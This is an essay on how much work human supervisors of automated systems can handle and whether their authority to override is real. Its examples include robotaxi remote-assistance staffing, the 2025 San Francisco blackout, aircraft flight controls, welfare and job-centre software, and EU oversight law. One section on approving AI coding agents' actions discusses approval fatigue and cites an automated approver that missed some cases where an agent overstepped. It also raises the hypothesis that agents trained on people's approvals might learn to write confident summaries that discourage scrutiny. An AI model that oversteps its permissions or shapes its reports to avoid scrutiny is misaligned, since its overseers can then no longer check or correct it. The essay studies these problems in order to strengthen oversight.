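People with too much work shorten their checks or leave cases waiting, while those with too little lose attention and are slower to take over from the system. Mary Cummings and colleagues had people supervise simulated unmanned vehicles for four hours with very little to do. The best performer concentrated nearly throughout, but some others did almost as well while distracted about 30% of the time, so a low workload is a risk but doesn't always lead to failure.

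### The fan-out formula

Robotics researchers have a simple formula for the number of machines one person can run. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich published it in 2003 and called the result "fan-out". Neglect time is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long a person needs to get it going again. Then

systems per person = neglect time / interaction time + 1.

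If each robot can run alone for 50 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of help, one operator can supervise 50/10 + 1 = 6 robots. While one robot gets help, the other five are working. This assumes that the robots need help in perfect rotation and that the operator never pauses.

In practice robots have to wait. Cummings and Paul Mitchell described three causes in 2008: the operator is busy with another robot, she needs time to reorient herself before she can act, or she hasn't noticed that the robot needs her. They added the waiting time to the interaction time:

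systems per person = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1.

With an average wait of 15 seconds, the same operator can manage 50/25 + 1 = 3 robots. In their simulation of unmanned aircraft, waits cut the predicted capacity by up to 67%, and the largest cause was operators failing to notice that an aircraft needed attention. Even when the aircraft flew autonomously and the operator handled only exceptions, capacity fell by 36%. Designers can't use the corrected formula to calculate capacity in advance, though, because waiting time depends on how many robots the operator has.

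### How busy is too busy?

Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain tested the limit in 2007 with 42 US Navy personnel, who redirected simulated missiles in flight to new targets while doing other tasks. Each controlled 8, 12 or 16 missiles. With 16, their situation awareness and their scores on three performance measures were clearly worse. Cummings and Guerlain concluded that performance declines once an operator is busy more than about 70% of the time, and noted a similar drop among air traffic controllers handling 17 aircraft instead of 10 or 11.

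The 70% figure is a sensible starting point for staffing because it leaves supervisors time to think and to deal with unexpected problems. The right figure may be higher if requests are much alike, and lower if each one comes from an unfamiliar street.

### Seventy agents and 3,000 robotaxis

Robotaxi companies now apply the same idea to whole fleets. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time for 3,000 driverless vehicles, or one agent for about 43 vehicles, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). Waymo served six US cities at the time. By August it served 15, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

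Much of the public information about the agents' work comes from an inquiry by US senator Edward Markey. Aurora (2026), Waymo, Tesla and four other companies answered his questions by letter, and *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) is based on their answers.

Waymo's agents help vehicles on request instead of watching them drive. When a vehicle meets something ambiguous, it sends a request, and the system assigns this to a free agent with the right training. The agent answers a question or suggests a path around an obstacle, usually within seconds, and is then free for another request. The vehicle keeps driving itself in the meantime and can reject the advice. Waymo also says in its letter that the vehicles resolve the vast majority of requests before an agent answers.

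Nobody has to keep watch, but errors that the vehicle doesn't detect never reach an agent. The vehicle can reject an agent's advice, but this safeguard is also imperfect. Markey's office cites an NTSB investigation of a Waymo vehicle that relied on incorrect information from an agent and illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended.

Tesla's operators also work from a queue of requests, but they have more control. They can change a car's path and, as a last resort, drive it remotely at up to 10 mph. An operator who is driving one car can't help another. If an ordinary request takes 20 seconds and one in 50 ends in five minutes of remote driving (these figures are assumptions), the average time per request rises to about 26 seconds, and each operator can cover about a fifth fewer cars.

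Whether 43 vehicles per agent is too many depends on how often the vehicles request help, which all seven companies refused to disclose. Waymo treats its request rate as a trade secret and argues that the raw number is not material because most requests need no answer. The objection is fair, but Waymo could publish the number of requests that do need an answer.

Without the real rate, an outsider can only work out what the staff could handle. Assume that a request takes 20 seconds of an agent's time and that agents are busy 70% of the time:

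- Each agent is busy for 2,520 seconds an hour, enough for 126 requests.
- Seventy agents can handle 8,820 requests an hour.
- If all 3,000 vehicles are on the road, that is about 2.9 requests per vehicle-hour, or one every 20 minutes.

The fan-out formula gives the same answer. A vehicle that requests help about every 20 minutes has a neglect time of about 1,204 seconds. With an interaction time of 20 seconds, one agent could handle 1,204/20 + 1, or about 61 vehicles. Seventy per cent of that is 43. Waymo's vehicles drive about four million miles a week, so the staff could answer one request for every 2.7 miles driven.

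The real rate may be far lower. In its letter to the companies, Senator Edward J. Markey's office mentions a former Waymo operator who reportedly intervened about 30 times a day, or fewer than four times an hour in an eight-hour shift. But that report dates from 2021, and the operator was anonymous. If it still described the job, agents would have too little work on an ordinary day. The rate could also be higher than the assumed limit if requests take less than 20 seconds.

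### When the requests arrive together

Requests arrive unevenly, even on an ordinary day. Suppose they arrive at random and some take much longer than others. If one agent works alone, is busy 70% of the time and spends an average of 20 seconds on each request, the standard queueing formula gives an average wait of 47 seconds. If the agent is busy 90% of the time, the average wait is three minutes. A shared pool of agents almost removes these waits. With 70 agents who are each busy 70% of the time, fewer than one request in 100 would have to wait, because somebody is nearly always free.

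The pool works because vehicles normally run into trouble independently of one another. On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its vehicles treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask an agent to confirm that they may go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests came in a "concentrated spike", and the backlog left some vehicles stopped in streets that were already jammed.

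Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing to California's utilities regulator. Signals began to fail at about noon, but the vehicles had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m. requests rose well above their usual level and answers slowed. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its vehicles were in the affected area at some point, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. More than 96% of those stops ended with the vehicle driving on by itself. Waymo notes that not all the stops were at dark signals, since ordinary traffic can also hold up a car for two minutes.

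The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), which reported on a city hearing about the incident in March 2026, wrote that more than 1,500 robotaxis had stalled. That can't be right if only 829 were in the area, and the figure probably refers to the stops. SFCTA also reported that staff or emergency workers had to retrieve at least 63 vehicles by hand and that an ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes. The surge also delayed answers on the hotline that emergency services use to reach Waymo, which held up the people trying to clear the streets.

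For job design, the totals in the filing matter less than its statement that vehicles unsure about a dark signal "wait until their requests are addressed". Waymo told Markey in its letter that most requests resolve without an answer. The two statements can both be true of different requests, but they describe different jobs. If agents normally need to answer only a fifth of requests and suddenly have to answer all of them, their work increases fivefold even if the number of requests stays the same. In Baum and Laux's terms, an agent whose advice had been optional became a gate, because the vehicle waited for an answer.

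Under the figures assumed in the previous calculation, a surge in requests from just over a quarter of the fleet would overwhelm the agents. If 800 of the 3,000 vehicles start asking for help ten times an hour while the rest continue at 2.9, total requests rise by about 64%, to roughly 14,500 an hour. Seventy agents working without a pause can answer 12,600. After an hour, about 1,900 vehicles' requests are waiting, and a new one will take about nine minutes to reach an agent. Waiting vehicles can also block one another, as Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted of some of the stalled robotaxis. Agents who treat each vehicle separately may therefore free them in the wrong order.

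Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the jam looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. The timeline supports him, because Waymo had five hours between the first dark traffic signals and the surge. Its rules for asking for confirmation also dated from its early days, when the fleet was much smaller. Cummings, who helped establish the 70% threshold, told Insurance Journal (*Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025) that regulators need to control how companies use remote assistance.

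Waymo has since added an alarm for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic signals, and a way to mark an area as blacked out so that vehicles there send fewer requests. These changes should help in another power cut, but they may not help with a different kind of unusual event. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reported that heavy traffic after a fireworks display on July 4, 2026, stranded dozens of Waymo vehicles in San Francisco's Presidio park, and that some ran out of power.

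### Approving what AI agents do

Robotaxi agents get requests from many vehicles, but a programmer can get a similar stream from a single AI agent, meaning software that carries out a task in many steps. The agent stops for permission to edit a file, run a command or connect to a website. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi write that after enough requests, people stop paying close attention to what they are approving, which they describe as approval fatigue.

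They argue that the job is harder than it looks because the same person uses and oversees the agent. She wants her task finished, and each careful check delays it. To judge one request properly, she may need to know the agent's plan, what it has already done and what the next step could damage. The agent produces this information faster than she can read it. They also suspect that bad approvals could make later agents harder to oversee. If developers train an agent on what people approve, and tired people approve whatever is easy to skim, the agent may learn to write confident summaries that discourage questions. This is plausible, but they have not shown it happening.

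Their position paper doesn't measure approval rates, but *Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of Anthropic's programming agent approved 93% of permission requests. That rate is consistent with fatigue but doesn't prove it. If one request in 100 is harmful, people who refuse 7% of requests at random will stop 7% of the harmful ones, while people who refuse every harmful request and six harmless ones per 100 will stop them all. Both groups approve 93% of requests, so telling them apart requires knowing which requests were harmful.

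Another Anthropic analysis, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), suggests that as users gain experience, they move from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in. New users let the agent run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. This may be a better use of their attention, although the figures don't show how many harmful actions the interruptions prevented.

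Medicine offers more direct evidence that volume matters. Jessica Ancker and colleagues (2017) studied how 112 primary-care clinicians responded to automatic reminders in their records system. With each additional reminder in a visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept one. Acceptance fell further when reminders were repeated. People tired of interruptions choose the quickest way back to work, which for doctors is dismissing a reminder and for programmers is approving a permission request. Visits with many reminders may also involve sicker patients and busier doctors, so the reminders may not explain the whole decline.

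### Work that expands

AI may not leave people with enough time for all this checking. In *AI Doesn't Reduce Work—It Intensifies It* (2026), Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye describe an eight-month study of a US technology company with about 200 employees. Employees who used AI worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and let work spread into their breaks and evenings, often without anyone asking them to. Some ran several agents at once. Engineers also had to review and correct the AI-assisted work of colleagues from other departments, which nobody had counted as part of their job.

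The study covers one company and had no comparison group, but a larger survey had similar results. Julie Bedard, Matthew Kropp and colleagues surveyed 1,488 US workers for *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (2026). Those whose work with AI required a lot of oversight reported 12% more mental fatigue than those whose work required little. People in demanding jobs may be more likely to get such work, so the survey can't show that oversight caused the fatigue.

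Both studies matter because the staffing calculation takes the number of cases as given. If a supervisor uses every hour the software saves her to start more work for it, her load returns to where it was, or higher, while her manager still thinks the software has freed her time.

### Fewer requests, samples, limits or reserves

The table compares the options for the robotaxi fleet at an assumed surge of 14,500 requests an hour. It omits sampling because every waiting car needs an answer.

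| Response | Requests an hour | Agents | Share of time busy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 14,500 | 70 | 115%, so the queue grows |
| The 800 affected vehicles ask half as often | 10,500 | 70 | 83% |
| 300 of the affected vehicles leave the road | 11,500 | 70 | 91% |
| 45 reserve agents join | 14,500 | 115 | 70% |

Cutting unnecessary requests is the cheapest remedy, and it also helps on ordinary days. For AI agents, Mitchell and colleagues recommend fixed boundaries within which the agent may act freely, automatic checks for anything that needs no judgement, and review of a finished batch of related changes instead of each step. Anthropic reported in 2025 that confining its programming agent to a closed-off part of the computer reduced permission requests by 84%. It has also handed many of the approvals to software, which missed 17% of cases in a small test on real instances where an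 agent had overstepped. A company that removes requests this way has to accept some errors that a person might have caught.

The workload also falls by less than the number of requests, because designers remove the easy ones first. If half of all requests take 10 seconds and half take 30, eliminating the easy half reduces the work by only a quarter. Motional's letter to Markey shows how the mix of requests can change. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote assistance in 2022 and about 6% by 2026. The letter doesn't give the total, so the number of other requests may have fallen, risen or stayed the same.

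Checking only a sample of cases suits work that can go ahead without a person's approval and where a missed error can still be corrected. A programmer can check one in ten of an agent's changes to a draft, but sampling does not protect against an agent deleting the only copy of a customer's records. A service can use samples to estimate how often the system makes mistakes, and then decide which kinds of case a person needs to check every time.

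Limiting volume is more reliable than telling people to be careful, provided the designer decides what happens to cases above the limit. Suppose the hypothetical screening service has a radiologist read all the cleared images each day between five and six o'clock. At the guideline pace she can read 60, and on an average day there are 40. After a two-day software fault, 120 arrive together. If the letters still go out at six, 60 women get a result that nobody has checked, and the log looks normal. The service should hold those letters until the next day. Holding cases is the wrong default for robotaxis, because a car that waits for an answer may block an ambulance. The operator has to limit the number of cars on the road instead, before a queue forms.

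Zoox's letter describes such a limit. The company tracks how busy its agents are and will reduce the number of available robotaxis, bring in more agents or transfer requests to another centre. Aurora designs its driverless trucks to make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if nobody answers. Both principles are sound, but neither company has published how they worked in a real surge.

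Reserve staff are the most expensive option, and they are useful only if they can start within minutes. Forty-five agents on call would increase the assumed team by nearly two-thirds for an event that might happen once a year. They also need regular practice, or they will answer slowly when needed. A company could keep fewer reserves by training people who normally do other work, but a city-wide emergency may occupy those people too.

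For long spells of oversight, Mitchell and colleagues propose compulsory breaks, rotation between tasks and shifts that share high-stakes work among several people. Practice varies widely. May Mobility gives its remote agents a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked, while Aurora's work 12-hour shifts with breaks. Mitchell and colleagues would also track whether people spend less time on each review while approving just as much, which could reveal fatigue before it causes an accident. They warn that managers could use this tracking for surveillance. Waymo already judges agents on handling time as well as correctness, which can penalise careful checking in the same way as ranking radiologists by images per hour.

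Companies should first reduce the number of requests, then set a limit that takes effect automatically, and keep reserves for the requests that remain. A company that relies on its average staffing ratio has not taken any of these steps.

### Finding a safe ratio

A single legal maximum, such as 40 vehicles per agent, would be easy to enforce but would apply equally to a fleet that sends a help request every ten minutes and one that sends a request once a day. A regulator would need to know how many requests require an answer, how long the answers take (including the slowest), how long vehicles wait in the busiest hour of the year, and how often agents answer wrongly, broken down by how busy they were at the time.

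The companies could produce most of this evidence now. Waymo logs every interaction, and several of the others audit their agents' answers. Companies could randomly assign similar requests, when the vehicle is safely stopped, to agents with a lighter or heavier recent load, and have reviewers who don't know the load check the answers. Just comparing busy and quiet hours would be misleading, because busy hours probably bring harder requests too. With about 3,800 checked answers in each group, companies would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in errors from 2% to 3%. At the assumed rates, the fleet would generate that many requests in an hour, so most of the work would be checking the answers. To run a similar test on people who supervise AI agents, developers would have to plant harmful requests among the ordinary ones and vary how many requests each person sees in a day.

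The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) has announced legislation with reporting requirements and has asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration to investigate. *Green Lights And Red Flags* (Mondaq, 2026) reports that the agency opened a public docket in July 2026 on new guidance that will cover remote assistance. If the guidance calls only for the number of agents and vehicles, it will omit the figures that determine whether an agent has time to think.

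## Who has the last word, and what has to back it up?

A robotaxi can reject its remote agent's advice, so more time to think would not by itself give the agent the last word. Supervisors in other jobs formally have the last word but hardly ever use it. Job designers therefore have to decide what supervisors may do to the system, then check that they have the time, knowledge and standing to do it.

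### Kinds of authority

The statement "the supervisor can override the system" may refer to several powers. The table shows what each power would be in the hypothetical screening service and how it could exist in name only.

| Power | In the screening service | What can make it worthless |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse consent | Withhold a reading, so that no result goes out | Managers count every delay against her |
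| Change | Turn a normal result into a recall | The form takes longer than the reading |
| Delay | Hold a letter past six o'clock | Nobody has the job of looking at held letters |
| Stop | Halt automatic clearing for the day | Only the supplier's helpdesk can do it |
| Escalate | Send a run of odd cases to the clinical safety officer | The officer doesn't have to answer |
| Take out of use | End automatic clearing until someone has found the fault | The hospital has too few radiologists left to read everything |

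A radiologist can refuse consent only for images that require her approval. For images the AI clears without her, she needs the power to delay or stop the process. If she can only change individual results, she may have to correct the same fault every day, because each change helps only one patient.

Mistakes in using these powers also differ in how much harm they can do. If a radiographer wrongly suspends clearing at her clinic, about four more women a day need two readers, which takes eight minutes at the guideline pace. If somebody wrongly switches clearing back on, women with cancer may get letters saying their results are normal. It therefore makes sense to let any radiographer suspend clearing on suspicion, but only the safety officer restart it.

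### Authority should match ability

In 2012, Frank Flemisch and colleagues, who were working on highly automated cars, proposed a principle for checking such arrangements: nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. When a parent and a small child cross a road, for instance, the parent decides when to go and answers for the result. Ability means having the skill and resources to do something, including enough time. Authority can belong to a machine as well as a person. Responsibility includes both the duty someone has beforehand and the blame they may bear afterwards. A fourth term, control, means actually influencing what happens.

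Suppose the screening service makes one radiologist answerable for all 40 normal letters that go out on an average day. She can hold any of them, so her authority matches her responsibility. But her rota gives her only ten minutes, enough to check ten images. She is answerable for 30 letters she had no time to check, which sets her up as a moral crumple zone. Telling her that she is free to hold any letter would not help. The service could instead give her 40 minutes, or make her responsible only for the ten images it assigns to her.

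Flemisch and colleagues also separate the authority to control something from the authority to change who controls it. In HAVEit, a European research project, the car could prompt the driver to take over, but it gave up control only after clear signs that the driver had done so, such as hands on the wheel and pressure on a pedal. If the driver did not respond, the car brought itself to a safe stop. A hospital can use the same rule at a change of shift, so that one radiologist stays responsible for the list until the next confirms that she has taken it over.

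The designers knowingly broke their own principle in one case. The car braked by itself in an emergency too sudden for a driver to handle, but the driver could still overrule it because the law at the time required that. Designers can use the principle to spot such a mismatch, but not to decide whether to change the law or the car. The principle is a rule for consistent design, argued from examples, rather than an experimental finding about which designs are safer. Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues later extended the same concepts from vehicles to AI-based systems in general in *Holistic Bow-Tie Model of Meaningful Human Control over Effective Systems*.

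### Airbus and Boeing

Aircraft makers have argued for decades over whether the pilot or the flight-control computer should prevail. These computers follow fixed rules that engineers wrote and don't learn from data, so they are not AI systems. But the makers had to decide what happens when a trained person and a usually reliable machine disagree, and they chose differently.

On the Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, the pilot's sidestick sends inputs to computers. In normal operation, their flight-envelope protection stops the aircraft from banking beyond 67 degrees, exceeding a set load or slowing until it stalls, however hard the pilot moves the sidestick. Boeing traditionally gave the pilot final authority. Its 777 also has computerised controls, but they only become heavier near a limit, and a pilot who pushes hard enough can exceed it.

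The case for giving the computer the last word is strongest when the crew has no time to spare. A crew that suddenly sees a mountain ahead needs the steepest climb available, which is just short of a stall. An Airbus pilot can pull the stick all the way back and the computers will hold the aircraft at that limit, while a Boeing pilot has to find it. When Chesley Sullenberger landed an A320 on the Hudson River in 2009 after birds had disabled both engines, this protection let him pull fully back without stalling, but it also reduced the effect of his last attempt to raise the nose before the aircraft hit the water.

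The case for giving the pilot the last word is that designers can't foresee everything. In 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747 fell more than 30,000 feet over the Pacific. The crew pulled out of the dive with about twice the load the aircraft was designed to bear, and they landed the damaged plane. A fixed limit on load might have prevented that recovery, although Airbus's defenders can answer that automatic protection would probably have prevented the dive. Computers can also act on false data. On a Qantas Airbus A330 in 2008, bad data from one unit led the computers to push the nose down in level flight, and at first the captain's pull on the stick had no effect. The drop injured more than 100 people.

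Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and responsibility in human–machine systems*, conclude that whether people must have final authority depends on the context, and they use probability theory to show when a machine should take over without being told to. An invented example, separate from their analysis, shows why context matters. A car detects an obstacle and can either warn the driver or brake by itself. Suppose that when the obstacle is real, drivers who get a warning avoid a collision 60% of the time and automatic braking avoids one 95% of the time, but that unnecessary braking causes a crash 2% of the time.

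- If 800 of 1,000 alarms are real, warnings alone leave 320 collisions. Automatic braking leaves 40 and causes 4.
- If only 10 of 1,000 are real, warnings alone leave 4 collisions. Automatic braking leaves or causes about 20.

Automatic braking is better as long as more than about 5% of alarms are real. But that share is an average. Once a sensor breaks, every alarm it triggers may be false, and a machine with final authority will keep acting on them.

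### The 737 MAX

That happened on the 737 MAX, where Boeing departed from its older practice. A new function called MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. It relied on one sensor at a time. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the control column stopped any automatic tail movement that pushed the nose down, but Boeing disabled this safeguard for MCAS. Pilots could still counter MCAS with a switch on the column, but it could start again about five seconds after they released the switch.

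Boeing did not describe MCAS, an automated flight-control system, in the pilots' manual. In October 2018 a faulty sensor activated it on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The crew countered it more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board. The day before, a different crew had met the same fault on the same aircraft, switched off the motor that moves the tail, and landed safely. The crew that crashed had the same cut-off switches, but nobody had told them about MCAS.

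Airlines had received instructions on using those switches before the Ethiopian Airlines crash in March 2019, which killed 157 people. The crew used them, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not move the tail back by hand. When they restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again. Like the Lion Air crew, they had the authority to stop the system. They also knew how, but they were not physically able to undo what it had already done.

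Boeing's redesigned MCAS compares two sensors and acts only once each time they show the nose too high. It also never moves the tail further than pilots can counter by pulling on the column. This last change is a useful rule for AI systems too, because it limits the machine's authority to what the supervisor can still reverse. In the screening service, a supervisor can stop a letter that is waiting to go out but can't take it back once a woman has read it.

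### How often people use an override

Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, are an encouraging example. When somebody reports possible abuse or neglect, software rates, from 1 to 20, the risk that the authorities will later remove the child from home. A hotline worker then decides whether to open an investigation. For the highest scores, an investigation is the default, and a supervisor must approve any exception.

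In a 2020 paper, Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied the effects of a technical fault that had caused the software to display some wrong scores. They found that workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where departing from it needed approval. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues studied four years of decisions at the same hotline and found in 2022 that workers disagreed with the software about a third of the time. Following the software alone would have produced a 20% gap between the rates at which the county investigated reports about Black and white children. The workers' decisions reduced it to 9%. The workers said they looked at the whole situation and allowed for what the software left out. They clearly used their own judgement, although the smaller gap does not show that each decision was right.

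From 2014, software in Polish job centres sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. According to HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, the software used eight facts from registration and 15 from a computer-based interview. The interview questions sounded open, but the clerk had to choose from fixed answers, including 22 for the main obstacle to finding work. About 2% of people were in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third.

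The software was supposed to advise clerks, who could refuse its choice. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that, according to early statistics, they did so in just under one case in 100. They rarely refused mainly because they lacked the time to consider cases in detail, but also because they feared repercussions from their managers if someone later questioned a decision. The labour ministry had also wanted more uniform decisions, which is hard to reconcile with leaving clerks really free to depart from the software. The government later decided to scrap the system.

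Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, examined how the clerks oversaw the system. *How context matters* (2025) groups the influences on such oversight into policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. This grouping is a useful correction to research that attributes weak oversight to how people think. A clerk who accepts a doubtful profile because people are queuing outside and her manager dislikes exceptions may have no automation bias, and a course on that bias would not change what she does.

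The two rates are not directly comparable. The Allegheny figure of a third of cases counts any decision that didn't match the score, while the Polish figure counts formal changes to a profile. But needing approval cannot be the main reason people don't override, since the Allegheny workers went against wrong scores even when they needed approval to do so. They also had information from the caller that the software didn't, and deciding about reports was already their job.

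### The nurses who carried the alerts

An override is of little use to someone who has to persuade a more senior person to act. At Duke University's hospital in North Carolina, a program called Sepsis Watch screens patients for high risk of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection that needs fast treatment. As the Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes it, a rapid response nurse receives the alert on a tablet and passes it to the emergency physician, who decides whether to start treatment.

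The nurse was responsible for getting doctors to pay attention to the alert but had no authority over the treatment. According to *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*, doctors sometimes responded to the warnings with indifference or suspicion and asked why the program had flagged a patient. "I wouldn't have a good answer because it's based on an algorithm," said Dina Sarro, one of the nurses who led the team.

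The nurses made the system work anyway. Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair* recounts how they used their knowledge of the emergency team's schedules. In *Repairing Innovation*, Elish and Watkins found that the nurses chose carefully how to communicate risk scores, worked around the professional hierarchy, and managed their own and other people's feelings. Elish and Watkins call this repair work and say it often goes unseen and undervalued. A hospital that adopted the same software without allowing time for these conversations would probably get worse results, and might blame the software.

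Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, who built and evaluated Sepsis Watch, argue in *The Human Body is a Black Box* (2019) that making a model interpretable is not enough. They recommend defining the problem in its context, building relationships with the people involved, respecting professional discretion and keeping up a flow of feedback. This is good advice for getting a tool into use, but the doctors' suspicion was also a form of oversight, because they could reject wrong alerts. If the nurses became very good at winning them over, doctors might accept more wrong alerts as well as more right ones. To find out, the hospital would have to check how many of the alerts doctors rejected were for patients who did have sepsis.

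It could also back the nurses with a rule under which a doctor who declines an alert records a reason and sets a time to look again, and a nurse who still disagrees can call a named senior physician. The nurse would then have the authority to escalate without first winning an argument with someone who outranks her, and the doctor would still decide on the treatment.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

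The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text of the AI Act's main rule on human oversight. It applies to high-risk systems and is mainly a duty on the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. The system must allow people to oversee it effectively while it is in use. "As appropriate and proportionate", those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
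- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

If nobody could cancel a screening program's automatic recalls, the program would be hard to reconcile with this list, though a supplier might argue that a power to cancel them was not "appropriate" there. The article does not mention delay or escalation by name. When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this rule as disproportionate for police, migration, border control and asylum, although a false match there can do a great deal of harm.

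The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. The deployer must also suspend use if it has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions. When the deployer is a hospital, it still has to decide which employee can suspend the system, including outside office hours.

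Neither article applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) left Articles 14 and 26 unchanged but postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to systems in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. The screening software belongs to the second group.

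Several exceptions narrow the rules further. If a type and model of system is on the market before those dates, the rules apply to it only after a significant change to its design. Systems meant for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. AI in machinery will get its own requirements under machinery law. For other regulated products, the Commission may limit Article 14 where product law already protects people equally well, but it cannot limit Article 26 in this way.

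Medical device law would be a weak basis for limiting it. In *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD*, Shojaei, Yakar and colleagues (2026) compared how the two laws apply to a program that reads prostate scans and issues some negative results as final, without a radiologist. They found that the AI Act covers human oversight at length, that medical device law covers it only in part, and that guidance on it remains limited. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has tried to provide some in its *Human oversight guideline*, and the 2026 regulation requires the Commission to write guidelines on both articles.

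For now, "necessary authority" and "necessary support" have no agreed meaning. The Act sets no number of staff, no minimum time per case and no limit on how much one person supervises, and it expressly leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that deployers control workload, while the explicit duty about automation bias falls on providers. They expect some providers to meet that duty by just putting a warning in the manual, and argue that this would be too little because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. Proving a breach would still be hard, since one bad decision doesn't show automation bias. Experts might have to look for signs in the records, such as 40 approvals time-stamped within a minute.

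### What the Platform Work Directive adds

A narrower law gives supervisors more backing. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, covers companies that organise work such as food delivery through an app and use software to assign jobs, set pay or suspend accounts. According to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2831* (2024), member states have until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law.

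| | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Platform Work Directive, Article 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Override | The system must make it possible, and overseers need the "necessary" authority | Overseers must have the authority to override automated decisions |
| Staffing | "Necessary support" | "Sufficient" people for effective oversight |
| Protection for overseers | None stated | No dismissal, discipline or other adverse treatment for doing the job |
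| Decisions that need a person | Two people confirm a remote biometric match, with exceptions | A person decides to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account |
| Review | The deployer monitors the system | At least every two years, with workers' representatives |
| If the system causes harm | The deployer suspends use if it suspects a risk | The platform prevents a repeat, if need be by changing or dropping the system |

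The protection for overseers is the biggest difference. It addresses the fear that held back the Polish clerks, though it would not have covered them, because they worked for job centres. Articles 14 and 26 don't protect a hospital radiologist who holds a letter, though other employment laws may.

The directive also leaves gaps. It does not define "sufficient", so a platform could assign three people to half a million automated decisions and argue that this was enough. A person must make the decision to close a courier's account, but they could approve the closure without reading the case, which is the problem Green warned about. Protection from punishment is hard to enforce when the punishment is a slower promotion. A national law could address some of these gaps by requiring platforms to publish how many cases each overseer handles and how often they override the system.

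### How to tell whether the authority is real

The override rate is easy to count, but it means little unless the organisation knows which outputs were wrong. The same is true of the approval rate for AI agents' requests. The Polish clerks overrode the software far too rarely if it put one in ten people into the wrong profile, but perhaps too often if it misplaced only one in 200. Planting errors would let the organisation measure how often supervisors override wrong outputs and how often they override correct ones.

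The organisation should also track what happens to overrides. The law firm DLA Piper advises organisations to record and analyse them, and to use patterns of disagreement to improve monitoring, training and the system itself. The records should show how long an override takes compared with an approval, how many overrides managers reverse, and whether people who frequently override the system get worse appraisals. Anonymous interviews would help too, because the log won't show that someone has stopped trying to override the system.

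Organisations need to run drills for powers that staff seldom use. On an ordinary working day, the screening service could ask a radiographer at one clinic to suspend automatic clearing as if she had seen a fault. If she has to ring the supplier, or if the letters still go out, she doesn't in practice have the power that the hospital's policy gives her. If she suspends it without trouble but first asks whether she will be blamed, the service needs to address that worry.

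## Do skill and motivation last in a supervising job?

A drill can show whether a radiographer is able to suspend automatic clearing today, but not whether she would still recognise a fault, or bother to look for one, after three years of working with the software. Experiments that last an afternoon can't show this either, because skills fade and jobs become tedious over months. There are few longer studies, and the best known comes from Polish bowel clinics.

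### Colonoscopy with and without AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software marks suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves. The usual measure of endoscopists' performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

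Four Polish clinics introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. They were taking part in a trial that switched the software on or off by date, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a fall of 6 percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5.

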